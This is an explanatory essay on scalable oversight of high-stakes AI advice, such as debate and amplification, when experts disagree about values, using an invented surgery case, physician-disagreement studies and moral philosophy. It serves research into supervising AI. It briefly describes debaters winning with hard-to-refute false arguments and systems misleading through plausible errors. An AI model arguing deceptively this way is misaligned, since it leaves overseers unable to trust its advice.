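# Scalable oversight of high-stakes AI advice when experts disagree about values

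## What is scalable oversight, and what is a disagreement about values?

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI work that people could not reliably judge unaided. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as how to make the best use of limited human supervision in training. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Both definitions are still current, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) includes both. *Confirmation bias* (2025) puts the problem most briefly, as getting a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably.

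Most of these methods rely on a careful person recognising the right answer once they are shown the decisive point. That is plausible when the point is a bug in a program or a gap in a proof. But advice on end-of-life care, triage, law or public policy often depends on how much weight to give to outcomes that everyone involved can already foresee.

### Why people need help to check advice

Much AI work needs no special oversight because people can judge it directly. Anyone can see whether a photo of a cat is labelled correctly, and a person who cannot do a backflip can still judge a robot's. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with easy cases like these and moves on to harder ones. An answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find. Even if someone else points it out, the person may be unable to tell whether the criticism is sound, since criticisms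 can also be flawed.

People can struggle to evaluate an outcome because the subject is extremely technical or complex, or because the effects arrive late, among other reasons (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*). Advice is often harder still to evaluate because it spans several professions, sometimes more than any one person has mastered. For example, deciding whether an injury qualifies as medical malpractice can take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law (Irving and Askell, 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*). Irving and Askell also point out that a system can mislead unintentionally. If it has learned only from human judgments, it may have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best, and its mistakes will then tend to sound plausible.

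### Debate, recursive oversight, panels and reviewers

An oversight method needs a protocol, meaning fixed rules for who speaks, who checks, who decides and how. The judge is the person or model whose verdict decides the outcome.

In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. Each system has a reason to expose weak points in the other's case, so the judge can follow an argument he or she could not have constructed. Irving and colleagues conjecture that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

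Recursive oversight splits a hard question into smaller ones, has those answered with AI help, and combines the answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version called iterated amplification, in which a person chooses the smaller questions, copies of the AI system answer them, and the person combines the results. Leike and colleagues propose a related method in which AI assistants help a person evaluate output. For example, someone grading a machine-written novel gets a plot summary, a grammar check and notes on the characters.

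An expert panel is a group of experts whose separate or joint judgements decide or inform a verdict. The experts may deliberate together, or each may cover only part of the subject matter. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses the second approach for tasks beyond any single expert, and relies on people who can say that an answer is wrong without knowing which one is right.

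An adversarial reviewer is a person or model tasked with finding flaws in a piece of advice. Unlike a debater, the reviewer does not have to defend a rival answer. A model can also review its own work this way.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also includes written principles that replace some human judgement, and supervision of a model's intermediate reasoning steps, in scalable oversight. Developers can apply a protocol to a single piece of advice, but the original proposals for debate and amplification were mainly about training. In training, a model learns from the judge's verdicts in debate, or from the combined answers in amplification, and then answers directly without any debate or decomposition. The model therefore learns from the values of the people in the protocol as well as from their knowledge.

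Scalable oversight is so far mostly a research programme. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) judged it too early to rank debate against its alternatives for AI agents in real use.

### What makes advice high-stakes

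Advice is high-stakes when acting on it has serious consequences and is hard to reverse. Often nobody can check afterwards whether the advice was right. After surgeons operate on a patient, nobody can see how she would have fared without the operation, and if she dies, her death does not prove that a forecast of a 60% chance of survival was wrong. Policy advice has the same problem on a larger scale. Christiano and colleagues mention economic decisions that people can perhaps judge by several years of growth, though learning this way is very slow.

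This removes a safeguard that other fields rely on. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that individual scientists have often judged badly, but physics advanced anyway because experiments kept correcting them. They worry that in AI safety research, a mistake could do damage before anyone notices it. A hospital can at least use the results of thousands of operations to improve its forecasts, but those results wouldn't settle how much a year in full-time care is worth to the person living it.

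### Facts and values

A factual disagreement is one that enough evidence would settle. For example, two surgeons disagree about facts when they give the same patient different odds, even if nobody has gathered the evidence yet. A value disagreement is one that remains when the parties accept the same facts, because they weigh outcomes, duties or wishes differently.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson made a similar distinction in the 1940s, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates it with two researchers who agree that two treatments may each cure a different disease, but who have money for only one treatment. Going over the trial data won't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about which disease should take priority.

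Stevenson thought that moral problems almost always involve both disagreement about facts and disagreement in attitude. His own example was a pay dispute. The union and the company have opposing attitudes towards higher wages, but they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford. According to a summary of his argument from Oxford University Press, the attitudes have a certain priority because they determine which facts are relevant, and the dispute ends only when they no longer conflict. Settling the facts can help resolve that conflict, but it can also leave it unchanged.

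It is easy to mistake a disagreement about facts for one about values, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of people who seem to differ over the justice of the death penalty but may really differ over its effects. Philosophers call a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best conditions for inquiry that people could hope for, and they do not agree on how much of the disagreement we see is radical. So it makes sense to look hard for a factual dispute before concluding that a disagreement is about values. In a clinic, it is at least as tempting to mistake a disagreement about values for one about facts. A doctor who calls an operation "futile" may mean that it will probably fail or that success would not be worth having, and a colleague who hears only a medical forecast will miss the value judgement in the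 second meaning.

The researchers who designed these protocols knew that human judgments mix facts with values. Irving and Askell note that when a person rates an answer as better or worse, the rating has factual and value-laden parts. Christiano and colleagues say the same of the step in which a person combines the answers to smaller questions. Leike and colleagues do not address whose preferences an AI system should follow or how to trade one user's off against another's, though they consider both questions important. They expected their method to work with any set of preferences, given enough feedback. That may be right for one user with settled wishes, the case they chose to study, but it does not help a hospital whose consultants want different things.

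Bowkis and colleagues come closer to the difficulty by separating crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and on which experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. They object that current protocols assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They are mainly concerned, however, with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so there is an error to find. Experts may also disagree on a fuzzy task because they have read the evidence correctly but want different things, and a remedy for misread evidence may not help with that.

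### An invented case: surgery at 82

The following case and its numbers are invented. An AI adviser has to say whether an 82-year-old woman, who cannot speak for herself, should have a major operation. Nothing she said or wrote earlier settles how she would weigh the possible results. Three experts review the advice, and they all accept the same forecast. With surgery, 60% of patients like her survive a year, and half of the survivors need full-time care while half live independently. Without surgery, 20% survive the year, all living independently.

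We can compare the options on a scale where a year of independent life counts as 1 and death as 0. On this scale, *w* is the worth of a year in full-time care. A *w* of 0.8 means that such a year is nearly as good as an independent one, 0 means it is no better than being dead, and a negative *w* means it is worse than being dead. The burden of the operation itself, including the pain and weeks in hospital, is *b* on the same scale. A *b* of 0.1 means the operation is as bad as losing about five weeks of independent life.

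Surgery gives her a 30% chance of an independent year and a 30% chance of a year in care, and she bears the burden whatever happens. Its value is therefore 0.3 + 0.3*w* − *b*. The value of not operating is 0.2. Subtract 0.2 from the first figure, and surgery comes out ahead whenever

0.1 + 0.3*w* > *b*.

The experts fill in the two letters differently.

| Expert | *w* | *b* | Value with surgery | Value without | Advice |
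|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.20 | Operate |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | Do not operate |
| C | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | Do not operate |

A thinks life in full-time care is still well worth living. C agrees with A about the burden of the operation but thinks a year in full-time care is worse than no year at all. B sees a little good in such a year but considers the operation twice as burdensome as the others do. B opposes surgery only because of these two views together, and would choose to operate if either of B's numbers were replaced with A's.

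The model is crude because it stops at one year and scores a patient who dies in the eleventh month as zero. But it keeps the facts separate from the weights, so that one can change while the other stays fixed. Suppose new evidence showed that only one in six survivors of the operation needed full-time care, instead of half. Surgery would then score 0.48 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.38 for C, all above 0.2. All three would choose surgery, though they would still disagree about what a year in care is worth. Their values lead them to different choices under the original forecast only because it leaves the two options fairly close.

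Facts can also change the weights themselves. *Cognitive and Functional Decline Among Long-Term Care Residents* followed 120,238 people in long-term care for up to five years. Of these, 13.4% became fully dependent, and their median survival from that point was 45 days. Someone who had expected years of dependence might well revise *w* after learning this. In the invented case, the numbers are those that A, B and C still hold after hearing all facts of this kind.

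The evidence suggests that numbers this far apart are realistic, though none of it measures *w* directly. In *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, Hanewinkel, van der Wal-Huisman and colleagues (2025) asked 333 visitors to a Dutch fair for people aged 50 and over to choose between imaginary treatments for a life-threatening illness. On average, the prospect of a nursing home counted against a treatment about two and a half times as much as living two years instead of six months counted for it. But roughly a quarter of respondents put length of life first. The respondents were mostly healthy people imagining an illness, and the exact weights are not very reliable, because five years of life came out as less attractive than two.

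In 2015 and 2016, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital surveyed people much closer to the decision. They asked 180 seriously ill inpatients to rate various states of health against death, according to CHIBE's *What do hospitalized patients say would be worse than death*, an account by one of the researchers. HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 53.9% of them rated needing care around the clock as equal to death or worse. Those patients in effect gave it a *w* of zero or below, while the rest rated it better than death. Unlike the woman in the invented case, all of these patients could speak for themselves.

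One debater could now argue for the operation and another against it without either saying anything false. A reviewer could check every line of the forecast and find no mistake. What can a protocol designed to find the right answer do here?

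## Is there a right answer when experts disagree about values?

A protocol can find the right answer about the 82-year-old's operation only if there is one. Philosophers disagree about whether questions like this have right answers, and their positions imply different views of what counts as failure by an adviser. But experts also disagree for reasons that have little to do with values, such as differences in information, skill or fatigue. So it helps to know first how much experts disagree, and how much of that disagreement comes from values.

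### How far experts diverge

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, came close to isolating values. They gave a US-based panel of 25 physicians 50 written cases, each with two recommendations to choose between. One case was a psychiatric emergency in which the physician had to decide whether to hold the patient against their will. All the physicians read the same facts, including the wishes of the patient or family, and the researchers tried to leave no obvious third option. Physician reviewers had rejected 60 of 110 candidate cases beforehand.

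The physicians on the panel often disagreed. The median case had a split equivalent to 18 to 7, so two physicians picked at random would disagree about it 42% of the time. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the panel's votes. Fleiss' kappa was 0.244, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Values may not explain the whole split, even though every physician had the same facts. A short case description leaves gaps, and two physicians may fill them with different forecasts. Each physician also answered each case only once, so we don't know how often they would have changed their answers on a second reading. To look for stable priorities, Chandak and colleagues used each physician's 50 choices to estimate how he or she weighed four principles: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. For 11 of the 25 physicians,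 the choices showed clearly unequal weights. For the other 14, the researchers could not rule out equal weights, perhaps only because 50 choices are too few. Some physicians do seem to carry distinctive priorities from case to case, but we can't tell from the study what share of the splits those priorities explain.

Values seem to matter less when physicians grade answers to health questions. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, includes physicians' judgements of whether AI answers meet written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion. Missing information made a large difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared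 with 13.2% when it involved no uncertainty and 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical and more information would not remove it. Value-laden wording in the criteria explained about 1% of the variation.

This is weaker evidence against the importance of values than it looks. Medical uncertainty differs from a conflict of values, because doctors can agree that nobody knows whether a drug works. The measure of value-laden wording was also loose. Three language models labelled the criteria and put between 71% and 91% of them in that category. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may be inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who looked twice at the same borderline breast biopsies reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time, and a change of values seems unlikely to explain that.

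How often intensive care doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment varies widely by region. *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021) covers 12,850 patients in 199 units across 36 countries who died or had life-sustaining treatment limited. Doctors withdrew treatment from 52.8% of these patients in Northern Europe and 5.8% in Latin America. The first Ethicus study, from 1999 and 2000, had already found large differences within Europe. Its withdrawal rates ranged from 5% to 69% across 17 countries, according to *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit*.

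Patients and resources also differ between countries, so these gaps are not a direct measure of values. Mentzelopoulos, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation and performance of an end-of-life practice score*, looked for explanations in data from 22 European units. After adjustment for age and diagnosis, doctors limited treatment more often in units with written protocols for managing symptoms at the end of life, in units advised by palliative care specialists, and in countries with legislation on end-of-life care. Decisions also varied with the doctor's religion. A score based on such practices partly explained the worldwide variation. However, laws and protocols themselves reflect values, since a country that forbids doctors to switch off a ventilator has made a value judgement.

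Doctors who work under the same law still disagree. *The ICUPASS Study* (Chacko, Kanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 83 intensive care staff in the English West Midlands how likely they would be to admit ten invented patients, on a ten-point scale. Among the 47 senior doctors, the middle half of the answers spanned 4 points for borderline patients, and also for patients whom eight other consultants had classed as clear admissions. If conflicting values were the main cause of the disagreement, we would expect answers to vary more for the borderline patients.

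Some of this disagreement is about forecasts. In a Canadian survey, *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients*, individual doctors agreed poorly in their predictions for the same patients. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, describes doctors as differing both in their forecasts and in what they call futile. Some evidence is directly about values, but it is second-hand. Many of the 204 nurses who answered the survey in *Variability in the pediatric intensivists' threshold for withdrawal/limitation of life support* thought the doctors they worked with differed over what chance of survival or quality of life was worth pursuing.

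The US military research agency DARPA assumed from the start that experts would disagree. Its In the Moment programme develops AI for battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) defines difficult decisions as those on which trusted people disagree and no right answer exists. It lists conflicting values among the causes, along with uncertainty and time pressure. Researchers in the programme try to measure the priorities behind a medic's choices. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents 62 triage scenarios in which each possible decision shows a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion. One question in a British trial in October 2025 was whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first, according to *Military medics trial AI for the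 battlefield*, a news story from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff. When asked to delegate to one of two AI systems, the staff chose the one set to match their own priorities over an unadjusted one 85% of the time. Trust also rose with similarity, with a modest correlation of about 0.2. These results don't show whose priorities are right. For example, one of these priorities was how far a medic favours patients from his or her own unit, and a medic who does so might well trust an AI that does the same.

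DARPA borrowed its way of judging AI systems from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers compare a computer's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. This works for organs because the organ has a real edge and the experts' outlines cluster near it. It works less well when experts split between two options, because either answer falls within their range. Comparing the weight given to each principle is a stricter test, since a system could give one principle more weight than any of the experts do. Chandak and colleagues did this and found that most of the 12 language models they tested fell within the physicians' range. But that range only describes what 25 physicians value, and if values can be mistaken, it would include their mistakes.

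### Is anyone mistaken?

Suppose that better forecasts and fuller notes removed every cause of disagreement except values, and the three experts in the invented case still disagreed about the operation. Moral realists would say that at least one of them is wrong, because they believe there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks and that people can miss. This fits the way people argue. A doctor who gave no weight to a patient's pain would seem to have overlooked something, and few people would put it down to unusual taste. Realists can also say that the right treatment varies from person to person, and that here it depends on the woman's own character and hopes. Expert A might then be right to want surgery for himself but wrong to recommend it for her.

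The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that moral disagreement is evidence against the existence of moral facts. Moral codes vary with ways of life, and he thought this was more likely because people approve of the life they already lead than because most societies perceive moral facts badly. Realists answer that self-interest, bias and false beliefs about the world can explain much moral disagreement. They add that scientists also disagree, yet nobody concludes that there are no scientific facts. Mackie replied that scientists disagree because their evidence is incomplete, which does not seem to be the usual reason for moral disagreement. The dispute depends on how much moral disagreement is radical, meaning that it would persist under the best conditions for inquiry. The medical studies can't settle this, because the doctors in them were busy and read only short case descriptions,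 which is far from those conditions.

Relativists hold that a moral verdict is correct or incorrect only relative to a standpoint, such as a person's values or a society's code. Gilbert Harman, who defended a version of this view from the 1970s onwards, compared morality to motion. A passenger can be still relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and it makes no sense to ask whether the passenger is really moving. In the same way, surgery could be right by A's values and wrong by C's, and neither A nor C would be mistaken.

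An obvious objection is that A and C would then not be disagreeing, any more than two people disagree when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". Some relativists reply that there can be faultless disagreement, in which two people hold incompatible views and neither is mistaken. Charles Stevenson's distinction offers another reply, since A and C want incompatible things for the same patient even if their beliefs don't conflict. Relativists can still find mistakes within a standpoint. An expert might do the sums wrong, or recommend something that his or her own values count against. But relativism doesn't settle whether a hospital should use the standpoint of the doctor, the patient, her family or the taxpayer.

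Another possibility is that neither option is better. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both, as may be true of a longer life and an independent one. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that two options need not be equally good just because neither is better, using what is called the small-improvement argument. Suppose someone compares a career in law with one in philosophy and finds neither better. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law better. But the person may reasonably find that law is still not better with the higher salary, in which case the careers were not equally good to begin with.

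Chang concludes that options can be on a par, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. She calls a choice between such options a hard choice. It may still matter a great deal which one a person picks.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity in terms of all the rankings of the options that a reasonable person is permitted to hold. One option is better than another if every permitted ranking puts it higher. Two options are on a par if some permitted rankings put the first higher and others put the second higher. In the invented case, if the weights of all three experts are permissible, surgery and no surgery are on a par under the original forecast. Under the more favourable forecast, surgery would be better judging only by the experts' rankings, so new facts can end parity even if nobody's values change.

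On this view, neither A, who chooses surgery, nor C, who refuses it, makes a mistake. But either would be mistaken to tell the family that the other choice was worse, as advisers often do.

Several philosophers dispute the argument for parity. John Broome, for example, thinks that "better" is vague in these cases, much as "bald" is vague for a man with thinning hair. It may also be that one option is better and we can't tell which. In that case people have a reason to keep investigating, whereas if the options are on a par, they have a reason to stop and decide.

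Another problem is who decides which weights are permissible. The answers of seriously ill patients in the Pennsylvania survey would make it hard to rule out C's view of full-time care, but those patients were judging their own lives. Someone might accept their judgement as reasonable and still object to a doctor making the same judgement about a stranger.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, extend Chang's idea from one person's decision to decisions that involve several parties. They point out that such decisions are political because the parties have different interests and unequal power. They also distinguish uncertainty about norms, which a system could reduce by learning more, from indeterminacy, where there is no prior standard or consensus to learn. If they are right, asking more people what they prefer will not always uncover an existing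 answer.

### Does expertise extend to values?

If there is a moral fact about the operation, some people may be better than others at finding it. In the 1970s, the American bioethicist Robert Veatch warned against inferring that doctors are better at this because of their medical knowledge. He used the term "generalization of expertise" for the assumption that someone with technical knowledge of a subject also has special authority over the value judgements in it. A surgeon may know better than anyone how likely the woman is to need full-time care, but can't work out from this how bad that would be for her.

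Doctors can reasonably reply that they have watched many people live with the results of their decisions, and may know, for instance, that some patients adapt to a loss they had dreaded. This deserves attention from anyone who has to decide, but it is information about how patients fare, and doctors can pass it on. Once the family has it, the doctor's own view of what makes life worth living carries no extra authority. People who need full-time care themselves may also know more than the doctor about how such patients fare.

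Doctors don't reliably agree even on which values are at stake. Chandak and colleagues asked eight physicians to label whether each option in their cases promoted, violated or did not affect each of the four principles. Any two physicians gave the same label 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a principle was involved at all, rather than whether an option promoted or violated it.

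Training in ethics looks more relevant. In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued that someone who understands moral concepts, knows the arguments and has time to gather facts and think should reach sounder conclusions than someone who doesn't. That is plausible, but the evidence is not encouraging. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order should make no difference to the right answer, but it influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, and specialists in ethics did no better.

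Sarah McGrath has argued that we can't check an ethicist's record against the moral facts in the way we can check a weather forecaster's against the weather. We can only compare the ethicist's record with moral judgements, including our own. Moral experts may still exist, but this makes them hard for outsiders to identify, and someone choosing an overseer for an AI adviser is usually an outsider.

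Ethicists can still earn deference for skills that other people can check. An ethicist can notice that a doctor has used "futile" in two senses, or that a committee's reasons for refusing one patient apply equally to another it accepted. A sceptic can confirm both points. It seems reasonable to defer to ethicists on whether an argument is consistent, and much less so on how many months of living independently are worth a year in care.

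### Should experts move towards each other?

Even if no expert has special authority, each might learn something from an equally good colleague's disagreement. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement. Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly.

David Christensen gave the standard example in 2007. Two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, which they have often done before with equal success. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, and neither should favour a figure merely because they worked it out themselves. Adam Elga defended a general version of this position, known as the equal weight view, in the same year. On this view, each friend should think before the bill arrives that, if they disagree, they are equally likely to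 be right, and should keep that estimate when they do disagree. A friend who says "I must be right, because I worked it out and got $43" is relying on the calculation in dispute.

Thomas Kelly objects that giving both answers equal weight ignores how well each person reasoned. If the friend who got $43 added correctly and the other made a mistake, the bill still supports $43, and Kelly thinks the friend who added correctly has more reason to keep their answer than the other does. Defenders of equal weight reply that the careful friend can't tell from their own perspective which of them made the mistake. Both sides can accept that the disagreement is evidence about how well one has reasoned. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) includes this kind of higher-order evidence among the benefits of disagreement, and argues that disagreement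 can improve work on objective tasks as well as subjective ones.

*Neurocritical care physicians' doubt about whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment*, an interview study, reports that some doctors accepted that their colleagues differed, stayed open to the possibility that they were wrong themselves, and tried to reach consensus where they could.

Moral disputes fit the restaurant example less well. Elga himself noticed that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions, such as when a person begins to exist and whether there are souls. If they set those questions aside, they may not have enough common ground left to judge whether they are peers. If each relies on their own answers, the other will look unreliable. Either way, the equal weight view does not require them to meet in the middle. Critics find this too convenient because it seems to excuse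 people from listening when their disagreement is deepest. The excuse is weaker in medicine, where two consultants who have worked together for years and agree about most of their patients have good grounds to treat each other as peers when they disagree about one.

Whether they should change their views also depends on whether there is a fact they could be wrong about. If there is, C's opposition is some evidence that A has misjudged the woman's interests, and A should become less sure. A would then also have to decide how to act while unsure about morality. If relativism is right, C's view is no evidence about whether A's verdict is correct by A's own values, unless C has noticed a slip in A's reasoning. If the options are on a par, learning that a sensible colleague would choose differently should make A less inclined to call surgery the better option, but it gives A no reason to switch.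 A and C may still have good reasons to compromise, because the patient needs a decision and they have to work together. But a compromise reached for those reasons is not a better estimate of the truth, and nobody should present it to a family as one.

### What counts as failure?

If there is a moral fact, an adviser fails by getting it wrong. This standard is very hard to apply, because nobody can look up the right answer about the woman's operation, and a vote among experts would only show what most of them think. Even a convinced realist therefore needs a way to recognise bad advice without already knowing the right answer. Relativists and believers in parity also need one, because they think several answers may be free of error. Four tests can work for all of them.

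- Fidelity to the person advised. The advice should rest on the values of the person who will live with the result, as far as anyone can discover them. It fails if the adviser's own values, or those of the typical patient, quietly take their place.
- Openness about the value premise. The advice should state which value judgement the conclusion depends on, and how the conclusion would change if someone judged differently. It fails if it presents a choice about values as a medical or technical finding.
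- Consistency between like cases. Two cases that are alike in their facts and in the wishes of the people concerned should get the same advice. It fails if the answer changes with the wording of the question or with who is on duty.
- A fair procedure. When people's values conflict and someone has to decide, those affected should have a hearing, the decision-maker should be known and answerable, and dissent should stay on record. The procedure fails if it leaves out people with a stake in the result, or hides the fact that they disagreed.

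A patient's chance of being admitted to intensive care, or of receiving palliative care instead, can depend on which doctor is working that day, and the family often doesn't know that another doctor would have offered something else. *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care* calls this arbitrary and unjust. It suggests that doctors who know their colleagues would offer a treatment should arguably offer it too, or at least tell the family that other views exist. An AI adviser could tell the family this without anyone first deciding who is right.

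If there is a right answer, as realists believe, opposite advice in two identical cases means that at least one patient got the wrong answer, unless the options were equally good. If the options are on a par, meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good, both answers may be acceptable. The patients can still complain that chance or a stranger's values decided something they could have decided themselves.

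An adviser can also be consistent and still fail the test of fidelity. The language models that Chandak and colleagues tested typically gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and they were about as decisive on the cases that divided physicians as on the rest. The doctors in a hospital are less consistent as a group, but they expose patients to a range of priorities, whereas a single widely used model could apply one set of priorities to everyone. Whether two cases count as alike must therefore depend partly on the wishes of the people concerned. Two patients with identical scans but opposite hopes should not get the same advice.

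Fidelity is hardest to apply when there is no single person to be faithful to. A medic with five casualties and one stretcher can't follow everyone's wishes, and a government setting a health budget has the same problem on a larger scale. Such decisions have to rest mostly on a fair procedure. Fazelpour and Fleisher explain how easily AI developers can undermine that procedure without meaning to. When developers settle disagreements by majority vote, the minority's view disappears from the data, and people who later use the system can't see that anyone objected. Fazelpour and Fleisher think this can make a system less accurate as well as less fair, because the minority sometimes knows more about the question.

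A realist will still worry that terrible advice could pass all four tests. A family might sincerely hold cruel values, and an adviser could follow them faithfully, openly and consistently after a fair hearing. The tests do not rule this out. They assume that law, professional duties and the rights of other people limit what anyone may recommend. Experts may disagree about those limits too. The tests' practical advantage is that, within those limits, an overseer can apply them to the woman's case without knowing what a year in full-time care is really worth.

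## What does debate assume about its judge?

The mathematical theory of debate specifies exactly what the judge must be able to do. The judge may know far less than the debaters and be unable to follow most of the subject, but the theory assumes that the judge answers the last and simplest questions correctly. In the case of the 82-year-old woman, those are the questions on which the three experts disagree.

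### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues defined the game in 2018:

1. Two AI debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge also needs an instruction for choosing the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest picking the debater who said "the most useful true thing".

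"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. The debate doesn't stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and of Alaska before hearing about the express service. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

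Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. If that is true, they hope each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat the claim as empirical, so it may hold for only some judges and questions.

The holiday example suits debate particularly well because the judge is also the traveller. A debater can correct the judge's mistakes about passports, and the judge's preference for warm beaches needs no correction. A doctor who judges a debate about the woman's operation also brings personal preferences, but to a decision about someone else's life.

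### Why one line of argument can be enough

A single debate leaves out most of the points relevant to a question. To explain why it can still give the right answer, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a text and answers yes or no. H must be fast, meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the text.

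On its own, H can settle only easy questions. If an AI system supplies evidence, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. An opponent extends its reach further. Call the debater who defends a yes the proponent. With *q* for the question, *x* for the proponent's statement and *y* for the opponent's reply, the proponent can win a short debate if

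∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes.

In words, there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply the opponent could make, H still answers yes. Each further round adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues offer this result as an analogy, and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

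One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, the proponent claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. It must then say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15. The true figures are four and two, so to reach seven it has to give a false figure for at least one half. Suppose it claims three for the upper half. The opponent picks that half, the proponent divides it again, and so on. After four divisions, the proponent is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to check that claim. For a million numbers, about 20 divisions are enough.

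The full argument for the answer is a tree that contains every number, but the judge sees only one path through it. That path is good evidence because the opponent, who was trying to find a mistake, chose every branch. If the proponent's claim survives, probably no other branch would have exposed a mistake.

The path ends at a leaf question, which the judge answers directly. Every competent judge would agree on whether 15 is prime, so it doesn't matter who checks.

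### The judge as an oracle

Later theory replaces H with a human-judgement oracle, a function that stands for a person's answers. The protocol can ask the oracle a question and get an answer, but it can't see how the person reached it. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box in this way. In the paper's own definitions, the correct answer to a leaf question is whatever the oracle answers.

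Most of this work has dealt with weaknesses in the debaters. The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real systems lack. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which one debater can easily produce a false argument that the other can't easily refute. For example, an argument might have a hundred steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step, and it loses if it attacks a sound one.

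Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed two partial solutions. Doubly-efficient debate (2024) works for debaters with limited computing power, but it covers fewer problems, and the debaters' work can still grow with the size of the whole tree. Prover-estimator debate (2025) avoids obfuscated arguments when a claim has a stable decomposition, meaning that small errors in the parts don't overturn the claim. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it can fail on a particular one. The opponent may also need a different strategy for each way of lying, which would make training harder.

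Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, and its guarantee holds for every question. The proponent breaks a claim into parts and states which parts are true. The opponent can object that the breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, and the proponent loses if it is. Otherwise, the opponent picks one part at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part.

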